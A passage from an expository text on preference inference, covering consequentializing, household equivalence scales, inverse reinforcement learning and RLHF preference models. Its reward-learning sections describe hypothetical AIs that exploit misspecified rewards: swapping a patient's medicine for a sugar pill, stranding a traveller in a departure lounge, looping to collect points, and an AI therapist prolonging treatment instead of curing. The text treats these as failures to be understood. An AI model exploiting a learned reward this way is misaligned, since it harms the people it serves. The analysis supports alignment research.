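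Byrnes thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI systems to care about the future, and he doesn't want them to ignore it. He proposes an AI that scores each plan twice, once for the future it leads to and once for how well it fits the idea of people remaining in control. The AI would combine the two scores, perhaps in a weighted average, and choose the plan with the best result. He concedes that an AI that cared only about future states would be better at bringing them about. A weighted average would also let a good enough future outweigh a loss of control, just as enough illness made it worthwhile to lock the door.

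### Turning duties into outcomes

Moral philosophers have argued about the same issues for decades. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, while their opponents think some acts, such as lying, can be wrong even when they lead to better results. *Consequentializing* rewrites the opponents' theories as rankings of outcomes. If I lie, every possible outcome includes the fact that I lied, and the ranking places such outcomes low. According to *Decision Theory*, philosophers including Louise and Portmore have developed this into a programme that aims to cover ethical theories that seem opposed to consequentialism.

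The rewritten theories still differ about what to do. Suppose you could prevent five other people from lying by telling one lie yourself. If you want as few lies as possible, you will tell it. If your ranking counts only your own lies against an outcome, you won't. But if one lie today would save you from telling five next week, that second ranking would also favor lying, unless it treats a lie you tell now differently from one you tell later. A strict rule against lying can therefore become a ranking of outcomes only if the ranking accounts for who lies and when. The same is true of a rule that an AI must not override a person's refusal. Two AIs could both rank outcomes in the broad sense, yet one that minimizes all overridden refusals might override one to stop other machines from overriding five, while one that counts only its own overrides would not. *Decision Theory* reports that Brown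 (2011) and Dietrich and List (2017) consider it a benefit of the rewriting that it lets us state exactly where ethical theories differ.

Absolute prohibitions are harder to rewrite as rankings of outcomes. A ranking can express an absolute prohibition on killing an innocent person by comparing outcomes first on whether the chooser kills one, and using everything else only to break ties. This works well enough under certainty. But almost any act carries some small chance of killing someone, so that chance would decide nearly every choice. Driving to the pharmacy for medicine slightly raises the chance of killing a pedestrian, and under this ranking no benefit to the patient could make up for that. Giving the prohibition a large but finite weight avoids this result, but then a large enough benefit could justify the killing. *Decision Theory* suggests that the fault may lie with the ethical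 theories, which should include an account of how to rank acts under risk. An AI's designers would need such an account too, since an AI almost never knows for certain what its acts will do.

### How finely may outcomes be divided?

Consequentializers add detail to outcomes to state a moral theory. Other philosophers do it to defend people who seem to break the rules of rational choice. The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small and a medium slice, the guest takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. If the outcomes are just slices of cake, this looks inconsistent, because adding a slice that the guest doesn't take has changed their choice between the other two. The choices make sense once the outcomes include manners, because "the medium slice when it is the largest" is then a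 different outcome from "the medium slice when there is a larger one", and only the first involves being greedy.

The economist Maurice Allais devised a more troublesome case in the 1950s. *Decision Theory* gives a version in which somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and you make two separate choices between lotteries.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
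| First choice: safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice: risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice: safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But within each choice, the last column is the same for both options. Savage's theory requires the chooser to ignore that column, and without it the two choices are identical. One defence of this pattern is that drawing ticket 1 feels worse when you have given up a certain $2,400, so the outcome in the first choice is really "$0 with regret".

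Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that this defence includes regret in one outcome but omits it from others. Somebody who plays safe and draws ticket 20 could regret missing the $2,500, and whether the defence works depends on how these regrets balance. Baccelli and Mongin also object that the new description rescues Savage's rule by making it inapplicable, because the two choices no longer have the same form.

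If there is no limit on new descriptions, the ban on circular preferences seems to forbid nothing, because anybody can remove a circle by redescribing the outcomes. The philosopher John Broome illustrates this with Maurice, who chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. His preferences run in a circle, like the pizza customer's. But Maurice could say that staying at home is cowardly when he might have gone mountaineering, but not when he might have gone to Rome. Treating these as different outcomes gives him four instead of three, and his preferences no longer run in a circle.

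Broome's remedy in *Weighing Goods* (1991) is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may split "staying at home" into two outcomes only if the alleged cowardice is a good reason to prefer one to the other. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this rule to argue against followers of David Hume who believe that no single preference is irrational, although some combinations of preferences are. If they allow every new description, they must accept that no combination is irrational either, but if they limit descriptions as Broome does, they must admit that some individual preferences are irrational.

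Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* (2022), rejects Broome's rule. Suppose someone prefers x to y and pays to get x, although rationality requires them to be indifferent. Under Broome's rule, x and y are the same outcome, so this person pays for nothing and breaks the rules of choice. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that they choose exactly as they should given what they want, and that what they want is irrational. Baccelli and Mongin, like the philosopher James Dreier, have a different worry, that a good reason that would justify Maurice's choices may not be the reason he had. If he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences formed a circle, then they are circular, even if someone else could justify them by appealing to cowardice. Baccelli and Mongin prefer to treat outcomes as different when the person actually has a preference between them,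 though they admit that this can be hard to find out.

Schwarz seems right that it is awkward to build a theory of good reasons into a rule for describing outcomes. But even if we accept Broome's rule, it does little to separate acts from outcomes. Most people have good reason to prefer staying healthy by their own choice to staying healthy because a machine locked them in. Broome's rule therefore counts these as two outcomes, and the act of locking the door is part of one of them. The rule excludes only differences that nobody has reason to care about, such as whether a person ate an apple on a Monday or a Tuesday.

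An AI that learns from people's choices has to take a position on this question. In *Objects of revealed preference* (2019), Schwarz considers someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana. They may prefer apples, want to leave the banana for a friend, or like taking whatever is on the left. If the AI describes the options finely enough to allow for all of these explanations, no option ever appears in two different choices, so the person's behaviour reveals nothing about how they rank anything. Economists usually solve this by assuming that people care only about the goods they receive. This lets them learn a great deal from each purchase, but it misrepresents anyone who left the banana for a friend.

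## What choices within situations reveal about preferred situations

Even if people care only about the goods they receive, some of their preferences never show up in what they buy. A couple with a baby buys nappies and milk and eats out less. Their purchases show what they want given that they have a baby, but not whether they are better off with one. The economists Robert Pollak and Terence Wales made this argument in 1979, and AI researchers later ran into the same difficulty when trying to infer people's goals from their actions.

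### Shopping with and without children

Poverty statistics compare households of different sizes, which requires deciding how much more money a family with children needs than a childless couple to live equally well. Economists express this as a ratio called an *equivalence scale*, where 1.3 means that the family needs 30% more. According to *The Analysis of Household Surveys*, a textbook on household data, the finding that poverty in the United States is less common among the elderly than among other people depends on an official assumption that the elderly need less than other adults.

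A household's purchases are enough to calculate changes in its cost of living when only prices change, but not the cost of a child. If the price of milk rises by a penny a litre and a household buys 300 litres a year, it needs about £3 more to stay as well off. Adding up many small changes like this gives the cost of a large one. When the change is an extra child, no purchase plays the role of those 300 litres in the calculation.

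Pollak and Wales showed that more data can't close this gap. Suppose a childless couple who spend x have a well-being of ln x, and a couple with a child have ln(x/1.3) + k, where k is whatever the child adds to or takes from their well-being apart from what they buy. Since k is the same whatever the family buys, it doesn't affect their purchases at any price or income. But it does affect how much they need to spend to be as well off as the childless couple, which is 1.3e^(−k) times as much. This multiple is 1.3 when k = 0 and 2.14 when k = −0.5. When k = 0.5, it is 0.79, so the family needs about a fifth less money than the childless couple.

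*The Analysis of Household Surveys* shows that some of the problem would remain even if k measured only the joys and miseries of parenthood and a poverty statistic should ignore them. If children had the same tastes as their parents and differed only in size, parents could give a child half or a tenth of an adult's share of everything without changing what the household buys. Real children need some different things from adults, which helps, but only with further assumptions about who uses what.

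In 1991, Pollak distinguished *welfare comparisons* from *situation comparisons*. If two households have different preferences, a welfare comparison has to match levels of well-being between them, and Ruiz-Castillo (1994), in *The Evolution of the Standard of Living in Spain, 1973-74 to 1980-81*, notes that there is no theory for matching them. A situation comparison uses a single set of preferences to rank different circumstances, such as "a child and £40,000 a year" and "no child and £30,000 a year". This ranking covers both goods and household characteristics, so it includes situation preferences. Purchases reveal only the conditional part of the ranking, which is how people rank goods given their household characteristics. Ruiz-Castillo assumes that all households share the same full ranking, which makes the comparison meaningful but doesn't identify the ranking.

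Demand data reveal changes in an equivalence scale but not its level. Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2006), in *Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power*, cite a 1991 proof of this by Richard Blundell and Arthur Lewbel. According to *Unique equivalence scales*, the identifiable part is a ratio of cost-of-living indices. Suppose milk becomes more expensive, and a childless couple then needs 2% more money to live as well as before, while a family needs 5% more. The scale rises by a factor of 1.05/1.02, or about 3%. It might go from 1.30 to 1.34, or from 0.90 to 0.93. We can tell that the price rise hurt the family more, but not which household was better off to begin with.

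Economists who publish a scale therefore have to assume something that purchases can't show. Ernst Engel's method, from 1857, treats two households as equally well off if they spend the same share of their budget on food. But young children consume a lot of food relative to other things, so parents fully compensated for a child's costs still spend a larger share on food, and Engel's method counts them as worse off. In 1943, Erwin Rothbarth suggested comparing households by their spending on things that only adults use, such as tobacco. In the examples from *The Analysis of Household Surveys*, his method makes a child about half as expensive as Engel's does. The book prefers Rothbarth's assumption because it is more plausible, and the data can offer little further support. *The Influence of Household Composition on Household Expenditure Patterns* explains that if a spending pattern that Rothbarth's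 method predicts were absent, that would cast great doubt on the method. Finding the pattern wouldn't establish the method, because other theories predict the same pattern and imply different costs.

Browning and colleagues ask the narrower question of how much money a woman living alone would need to consume as well, by her own standards, as she does in her marriage. Given a model of how couples share things, researchers can answer this from the purchases of couples and single people, because the question leaves out what the marriage itself was worth to her. The answer helps in deciding how much life insurance a couple should buy, but that amount would not compensate a widow for her grief.

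### Potential shaping

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means looking for a reward function that would explain somebody's observed actions. Often several reward functions would produce exactly the same data, however much of it there is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call the reward *partially identifiable* in such cases.

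Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described one family of such rewards in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s), called a *potential*, for each state s. Then add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from a state s to a state s′. Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

This is known as *potential shaping*, and almost all of it cancels out. Arriving in a state s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s₁), discounted to γΦ(s₁). Only the starting state's −Φ(s₀) remains, and it doesn't depend on what the person does. So Q(s,a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s), and the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), stays the same. Potential shaping can therefore change the value of each state by any amount without changing the person's choices.

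To see this in the medical example, suppose Anna and Ben each have a chronic illness. Taking medicine today guarantees a well day tomorrow, and skipping it guarantees an ill one. γ is 3/4. Anna has the scores from the original table. Applying potential shaping to her scores gives Ben's, with a potential of 0 for being well and −8 for being ill.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Well, takes medicine | 8 | 8 |
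| Well, takes nothing | 10 | 4 |
| Ill, takes medicine | 4 | 12 |
| Ill, takes nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Value of being well | 32 | 32 |
| Value of being ill | 28 | 36 |

Both do best by taking medicine every day. If they do, a person who is well at the start scores 8 a day forever, which is worth 8/(1 − 3/4) = 32. Being ill at the start is worth 4 + 3/4 × 32 = 28 to Anna and 12 + 3/4 × 32 = 36 to Ben. So Anna would rather be well, and Ben would rather be ill.

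Anna and Ben take the medicine for different reasons. On a well day, Anna loses 2 points by taking it, but waking up well tomorrow is worth 3 points to her today (3/4 of 4), so she gains 1. Ben scores 4 points more today if he takes it, perhaps because he feels guilty when he skips it. He loses 3 points by missing a day in bed, so he also gains 1. On an ill day, they both gain 7 points by taking the medicine instead of skipping it.

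Mistakes needn't distinguish Ben from Anna either. In a standard model of imperfect choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA(s,a)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, Anna and Ben would each skip the medicine on 27% of well days and on about one ill day in 1,100. If we know β, we can use these frequencies to work out how strongly each person prefers one option over the other (by 1 point when well and 7 points when ill), not just which option they prefer. But we still can't work out which situation either person prefers.

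Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the values could be anything at all. They study people who choose better actions more often but every action sometimes. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) the probability that the action leads to s′, and λ a measure of how random the choices are. Pick any value v(s) for every state. Exactly one reward function then produces both the observed choices and those values:

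f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

The choices supply too few numbers to determine the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the choices supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. In the medical example, the choices supply two numbers for four rewards.

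A learning method that returns a single reward function has to fill this gap somehow. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy methods, a popular family, do so with a formula analogous to assuming that all states have the same value, which treats the person as someone who never looks ahead.

The gap may be harmless. As Skalse and colleagues explain, we don't need to know which reward function is correct if all the candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. An AI that only decides whether to hand out the medicine would do the same for Anna and Ben. But suppose the AI can also replace one pill with a sugar pill, so that a well person takes what they believe is medicine and wakes up ill. This lowers the total from 32 to 8 + 3/4 × 28 = 29 with Anna's scores, but raises it to 8 + 3/4 × 36 = 35 with Ben's. So an AI that had watched Anna for years and settled on Ben's scores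 would make the swap.

This happens because the table attaches rewards only to states and actions. Proper potential shaping subtracts 6 points whenever a well person becomes ill, however it happens. If the AI also subtracted them for the sugar pill, the swap would lower the total to 29 with either set of scores. But the table subtracts them only when a well person takes nothing, so they are not subtracted for the sugar pill.

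### Taking a train

This argument seems to prove too much, since people choose between situations all the time. Someone in Leeds who takes the train to York instead of Hull has chosen both an act and where to be. Surely this shows something about which city they would rather be in.

It does if reward depends on states alone. Otherwise they might simply like the journey to York, just as Ben's reward for taking his medicine could conceal a preference for being ill. With state-only rewards, Cao and colleagues' formula gives

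λ log[π(York) / π(Hull)] = γ[v(York) − v(Hull)].

A traveller who takes the York train more often must therefore place a higher value on being in York.

That value includes everything that happens afterwards. The traveller might choose Doncaster over Hull only because Doncaster has better connections. But an observer who sees their choices in every city, and knows where each train goes, can subtract the value of the later stops to find the reward for being in each city. This works because, for any fixed policy, each set of state-only rewards corresponds to exactly one set of values and vice versa, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows.

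The traveller's options must also connect the cities. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if there is a state from which the person could go to either. When actions have predictable results, choices identify state-only rewards, up to a constant added to all of them, if and only if chains of such links join all the states. A commuter who spends every night in one of several homes and every day in one of several offices doesn't meet this condition. Their choices reveal how they rank the homes and how they rank the offices. But adding c to the reward for every home and subtracting c/γ from the reward for every office changes none of their choices, so we can't tell whether they would rather be at home or at work.

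A person's choices can contradict the assumption that only states matter. Anna will be well tomorrow if she takes her medicine and ill if she skips it, whatever her health today. If she cared only about states, the medicine would be worth the same to her on well days as on ill days. But it is worth 1 point on well days and 7 on ill days, so no state-only reward fits her choices. We could keep the assumption by dividing states more finely, for example into "well" and "well but nauseous from the medicine", but the observer would then have more states to compare and need more choices to compare them.

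### Data that would settle more

Writing about household spending, Kapteyn says the obvious remedy for an identification problem is additional information. One source is how the same person behaves under different conditions. If the medicine stopped preventing illness, and Anna and Ben both knew this, Anna would stop taking it on well days (10 beats 8) and Ben would continue (8 beats 4). Their choices would also differ if they became less patient and counted tomorrow's rewards at a quarter instead of three quarters. Anna would then skip the medicine on well days, and Ben would still take it.

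Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors, are generally enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. An observer has to assume that people's tastes stayed the same while their conditions changed, which is doubtful for someone whose treatment has just stopped working. If the two conditions are too similar, small errors in the observed choices become large errors in the estimated rewards. The observer also needs to know how patient people are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that some reward functions that no amount of data could distinguish at one discount factor imply different behaviour at another.

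People also choose directly between some situations. Many couples choose to have children, and one can argue that these couples must be better off with them. On this view, a child's costs are no more a loss to the parents than the price of a car is to somebody who wanted it. *The Analysis of Household Surveys* accepts this argument if "better off" refers to the parents' own well-being, though it notes that people don't control their fertility perfectly. Bradbury, in *The welfare interpretation of consumer equivalence scales*, adds that the children didn't choose. Parents may have accepted a lower standard of living in exchange for the joys of parenthood, but their choice doesn't show that the children are well off. Bradbury therefore sees a case for using different scales for adults and children in the same household.

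A choice of this kind also reflects what the chooser expected, which may be very different from what happened. It shows only that one situation seemed better than another, not how much better.

Willingness to pay can measure how much someone prefers one situation to another. We could ask how much Anna would pay to be well tomorrow, or how much somebody would have to be paid to give up social media. If Anna would pay £50 and Ben would pay nothing, we have learned something we couldn't have learned from watching them take medicine for years. Comparing these amounts between people is risky, because £50 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Comparing them within one person's life can also go wrong, since money may be worth more or less to somebody who is ill. What people say they would pay may also differ from what they do when they actually have to pay.

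The simplest way to learn which situations people prefer is to ask them. The pairwise comparisons that developers use to train AI systems are a form of asking. Asking can also cover situations that nobody could choose between, such as having been born in a different century. But people may answer without having experienced both situations, or give the answer that sounds respectable. A parent who regrets having children might not say so in a survey. If people rate their own lives instead, the same score can stand for different levels of well-being, because a person who has been ill for years may call a day "good" that they would once have called terrible.

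### People who choose badly

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how people get from what they want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. With a suitable planner, any reward function can fit any behaviour. Someone who takes medicine when ill may want to be healthy and plan sensibly, want nothing and take medicine by reflex, or want to be ill and always choose the worst action for that goal.

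This problem is more serious than the one Cao and colleagues found, which left preferences within each situation intact. Someone who takes the medicine when ill may prefer not to, if they get every decision wrong, so we can't infer even that preference from their choice. Observing people in different environments doesn't help either. If the medicine stops working, Anna stops taking it on days when she is well, but so does someone with exactly the opposite rewards who always picks the worst action by their own standards.

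Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails too. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a short addition to a computer program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Explaining everything as reflex is simpler than any realistic account of human biases. Simplicity does depend on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct account of human psychology is a single character. Their claim is therefore about languages that people would consider reasonable, which have no settled definition.

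Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply. People seem to share many of these already, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. A weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, is enough to rule out the possibility that someone gets everything wrong. Ordinary mistakes are harder to identify. Someone who keeps skipping a preventive medicine may dislike its side effects, give too little thought to the future, or not mind being ill, and a reminder would make sense only in some of these cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that infers preferences together with particular errors, such as impatience or planning only a few steps ahead, but the designers of such a system still have to decide in advance which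 kinds of behaviour count as errors.

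## How reward learning from human comparisons scores outcomes or decisions

Developers who train AI systems on people's answers also have to assume something about how those people judge. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a person watches many pairs of short clips of behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. The developer finds a reward function that would make those picks likely, then trains the AI to maximise it. But a person might pick the clip in which better things happened, or the clip in which the AI made better decisions. These can be different clips, so a developer who mistakes one kind of judgement for the other learns the wrong reward function.

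### Two models of the judge

Most developers assume that people compare *partial returns*. The partial return of a clip, written Σr, is the sum of the rewards in it. The probability that somebody prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

P(1 over 2) = σ(Σr₁ − Σr₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regrets instead. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s₁ is

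regret = V*(s₀) − (Σr + V*(s₁)),

where V* is the value of a state to somebody who acts as well as possible from then on. In words, regret is the total that was available at the start, minus what the clip collected and what is still available at the end. People should prefer the clip with less of it:

P(1 over 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose a walker loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal ten steps away. In one clip it takes two steps away from the goal, and in another it takes two steps towards it. Both clips have a partial return of −2. The first clip leaves the walker twelve steps from the goal, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The second leaves the walker eight steps away, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. People should pick each clip half the time if they compare partial returns, but should pick the second 98% of the time if they compare regrets.

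Luck complicates this. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and pays $100 with a chance of 1 in 200, so that it loses 50 cents on average. A clip in which somebody buys the ticket and wins has a high partial return, and the formula above gives it a negative regret because the buyer ends up $99 better off. To judge the decision alone, Knox and colleagues replace what actually happened with what one could expect:

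regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] = −Σ A*(s,a),

where the sum runs over the steps of the clip. The winner's regret is now 50 cents, the same as a loser's. A judge could therefore score what happened during a clip, how much better off it left the agent, or how good the decisions were. The last two agree unless chance plays a part.

A judge's answers reflect which situations they prefer if they compare partial returns, but not if they compare regrets. Suppose a judge sees two one-day clips from the medical table in the first section, one of an ill person taking medicine and one of a well person taking it, and today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's health. A judge who compares partial returns will probably prefer the well person's day, by 8 points to 4. A judge who compares regrets will probably prefer the ill person's day, because medicine was the right choice for the ill person and a 2-point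 mistake for the well one. The judge who compares regrets may also much prefer health to illness, but their answer doesn't show it.

Knox and colleagues prove that an AI could learn which policies are best from unlimited comparisons based on regret. Those comparisons still wouldn't reveal which situations are best. Anna and Ben, the two patients in the previous section, would answer every regret comparison alike, although only Anna would rather be well. One comparison of partial returns could distinguish them, since taking medicine on an ill day scores 4 for Anna and 12 for Ben.

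However, partial returns can fail to reveal the best policy. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. An error-free judge who looks only at outcomes will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Similarly, adding 2 to the reward for every step of the walk doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. But the walker then gains a point with each step instead of losing one, so it does best by never reaching the goal.

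### How people actually judge

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Fifty people then gave 1,812 preferences between clips. The typical probability assigned to a person's actual answer was 54% for the partial return model, 57% for the regret model and 50% for guessing (average prediction errors of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.69). The regret model's lead is small but fits another finding. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

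With all the data, both models led to nearly optimal driving. With small amounts of data, the regret model did so more often.

Because the van always went where the driver steered it, this experiment can't show whether people judged the driver's decisions or how much the van's situation improved during the clip. It shows only that they considered more than the rewards in the clip.

People can also learn to judge differently. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of making people's answers fit a chosen preference model. In the first experiment, 124 people compared clips of the van. Some were shown each clip's partial return, some its regret and some neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their answers moved towards the preference model based on whichever number they saw. This method wouldn't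 work in practice, since a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function.

In the second experiment, training people to calculate either partial return or regret also worked while they stayed with the delivery task. When they moved on to a new game with a spaceship, partial return training still had an effect, but regret training had none. The researchers suspect that regret training tired people out. They also note that it had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people already fitted the regret model better than the partial return group fitted the partial return model. The easiest method was to change only the question on the screen, and this had significant effects for some models in some settings.

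These results suggest that developers should ask people explicitly whether they are judging decisions or situations. When the question is unclear, people seem to consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends, and most software doesn't account for this.

### When software mistakes advantage for reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but the software models their judgments as based on partial return. The software fits a score to each action so that the sums of these scores explain people's answers. Advantages meet this requirement, so the software learns an estimate of the advantage function and uses it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines the consequences.

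If the estimate is perfect, the agent still behaves well. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so the most an agent can collect from any state is 0, by always choosing the best action. This is potential shaping, with V* as the potential. The agent then values every situation equally, but it still accounts for later effects because the advantages include them.

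An imperfect estimate of the advantage can make the agent go in circles. In the walking example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the overall level of the scores, so the software could set them all 1.5 points too high. A step towards the goal would then score 1.5 and a step away −0.5, so walking back and forth would gain 1 point per round trip. An agent that maximises its total score would do this forever, because it would stop gaining points once it reached the goal. If the scores are too low instead, an agent may rush to finish a task that it ought to continue.

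An agent that picks the highest-scoring action at each step avoids both problems, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which is highest. The paper compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 training runs on small grids. It predicted which kind would do better based on whether the agent could find a loop with a positive total score. The two kinds performed differently in 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue after the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step, brought the scores closer to the right level but did not fully correct them.

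### When software mistakes value for reward

Other software attaches rewards to states instead of actions, and this can go wrong even with perfect data. Marklund and colleagues show how with an example of three states, which we can picture as home, an airport departure lounge and a holiday. A day at home scores 0, a day in the lounge −1 and a day on holiday 20. On each day at home, someone trying to travel has a 1 in 15 chance of reaching the lounge the next day. From there, they can stay in the lounge or go on holiday for a day, after which they return home.

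The best policy is to keep travelling. A full cycle takes 17 days on average (15 at home, one in the lounge and one on holiday) and scores 19 points, or about 1.1 a day. Under this policy, being in the lounge is worth 16.8 points more than being at home, because the holiday is about to begin. Being on holiday is worth 18.9 points more than being at home.

Suppose people compare two clips that each show a single move from the same state. Marklund and colleagues assume that people add the value of the state where a clip ends to the rewards collected on the way. The starting state contributes equally to both clips, so the answers depend only on the difference in value between the two end states. Software built on the partial-return assumption treats this as a difference in reward. If chains of comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

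An AI that maximises this learned reward keeps the person in the lounge. If home counts as zero, the AI gets 16.8 points for each day in the lounge, but would get only about 2.1 points a day from the travelling policy. The person scores −1 every day, the worst average any policy can produce. The AI pursues the situations people prefer because the software recorded a situation preference as a reward, not because anyone decided it should.

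The learned reward doesn't have to be pure value for this to happen. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − w)·r + w·V*,

where c is positive, c and k only change the scale, and the weight w is above 0 and at most 1. In the example, a weight of about 13% is enough to strand the person in the lounge. If the holiday scored 1,000 and the daily chance of reaching the lounge were 1 in 1,000, about 0.2% would be enough. They prove that any fixed weight, however small, produces the worst outcome if the holiday is good enough and hard enough to reach. The danger comes from a combination of excellent states that one can't visit often and unpleasant states that lead to them, where one can stay as long as one likes.

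Advantage does not have this problem, because it subtracts the value of already being in the lounge. Another day there has an advantage of about −2.1, and leaving for the holiday has an advantage of 0. The same people could give the same answers in both cases, because when two clips start in the same state, subtracting that state's value from both doesn't change which is better. So a designer's choice to score states rather than actions can turn sensible answers into a harmful reward.

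Marklund and colleagues find a similar pattern in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ends. The agent went to the top rung and stayed there. Its learned reward was high in states where people expected points to follow, and it could collect that reward indefinitely by not moving.

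Marklund and colleagues admit that their exact definition is probably too strict for real systems. A stuck game character does little harm, but they also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for longer. If the learned reward is high for these early successes, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by curing the patient.

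### One prompt at a time

For a language model, the situation is the prompt, which includes the whole conversation so far, and the action is a complete reply. Developers usually ask people to compare two replies to the same prompt. If r(x,y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, the standard model of their answers is

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)).

If we add any number f(x) to the score of every reply to prompt x, it cancels in the subtraction, so we can't infer it from the comparisons. This means we can use the comparisons to rank replies to the same prompt, but not to rank the prompts. In the first section's example of two short poems about a goldfish, the readers' choices would be the same whether f(x) were high for poetry requests and low for everything else, or the other way round.

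Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that f(x) makes no difference to the trained model either. Developers generally ask for a high reward without too much departure from the original model, π₀. The best policy under that constraint is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where β sets the penalty for departing from the original and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the scores multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same amount. The method that gives their paper its name goes a step further and removes the separate reward function. Solving the equation for r gives

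r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and the last term, which is hard to calculate, depends only on the prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on people's choices without ever estimating how good a prompt is overall.

The overall level of a prompt's scores does matter to a developer who wants to pick the best replies across many prompts, for example as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this with replies that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. When six reward models each chose the top 30% of replies, the chosen replies had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then estimated each prompt's average score from separate replies and subtracted it from the scores of that prompt's replies. This left the order of replies within every prompt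 unchanged, but the average rating of the selected replies fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. One model that had learned only from pairwise comparisons lost about three quarters of its lead over random selection.

So that model's scores did contain useful information about prompts, even though its training objective didn't require any. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) suggest two reasons in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. A reward model is trained on many prompts with only a few replies each, which may lead it to learn a single scale that works for all of them. Some replies, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

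Training can deliberately include the average rating of each prompt's replies, which comparisons between those replies leave out. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some small models to match this average and others to match only the differences between replies. At the larger of two sizes, the models trained only on differences were slightly better at ranking replies to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct compared with 75.3%. But when selecting from the whole collection, they chose replies rated about 0.12 points lower. A system can therefore get better at ranking within a situation while getting worse at comparing across situations.

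These prompt averages measure how helpful the replies to a prompt were, not which situations people prefer. Someone who gives a 4 to advice about a flooded kitchen and a 2 to a dull poem would presumably still prefer not to have a flooded kitchen.

### Comparing replies to different prompts

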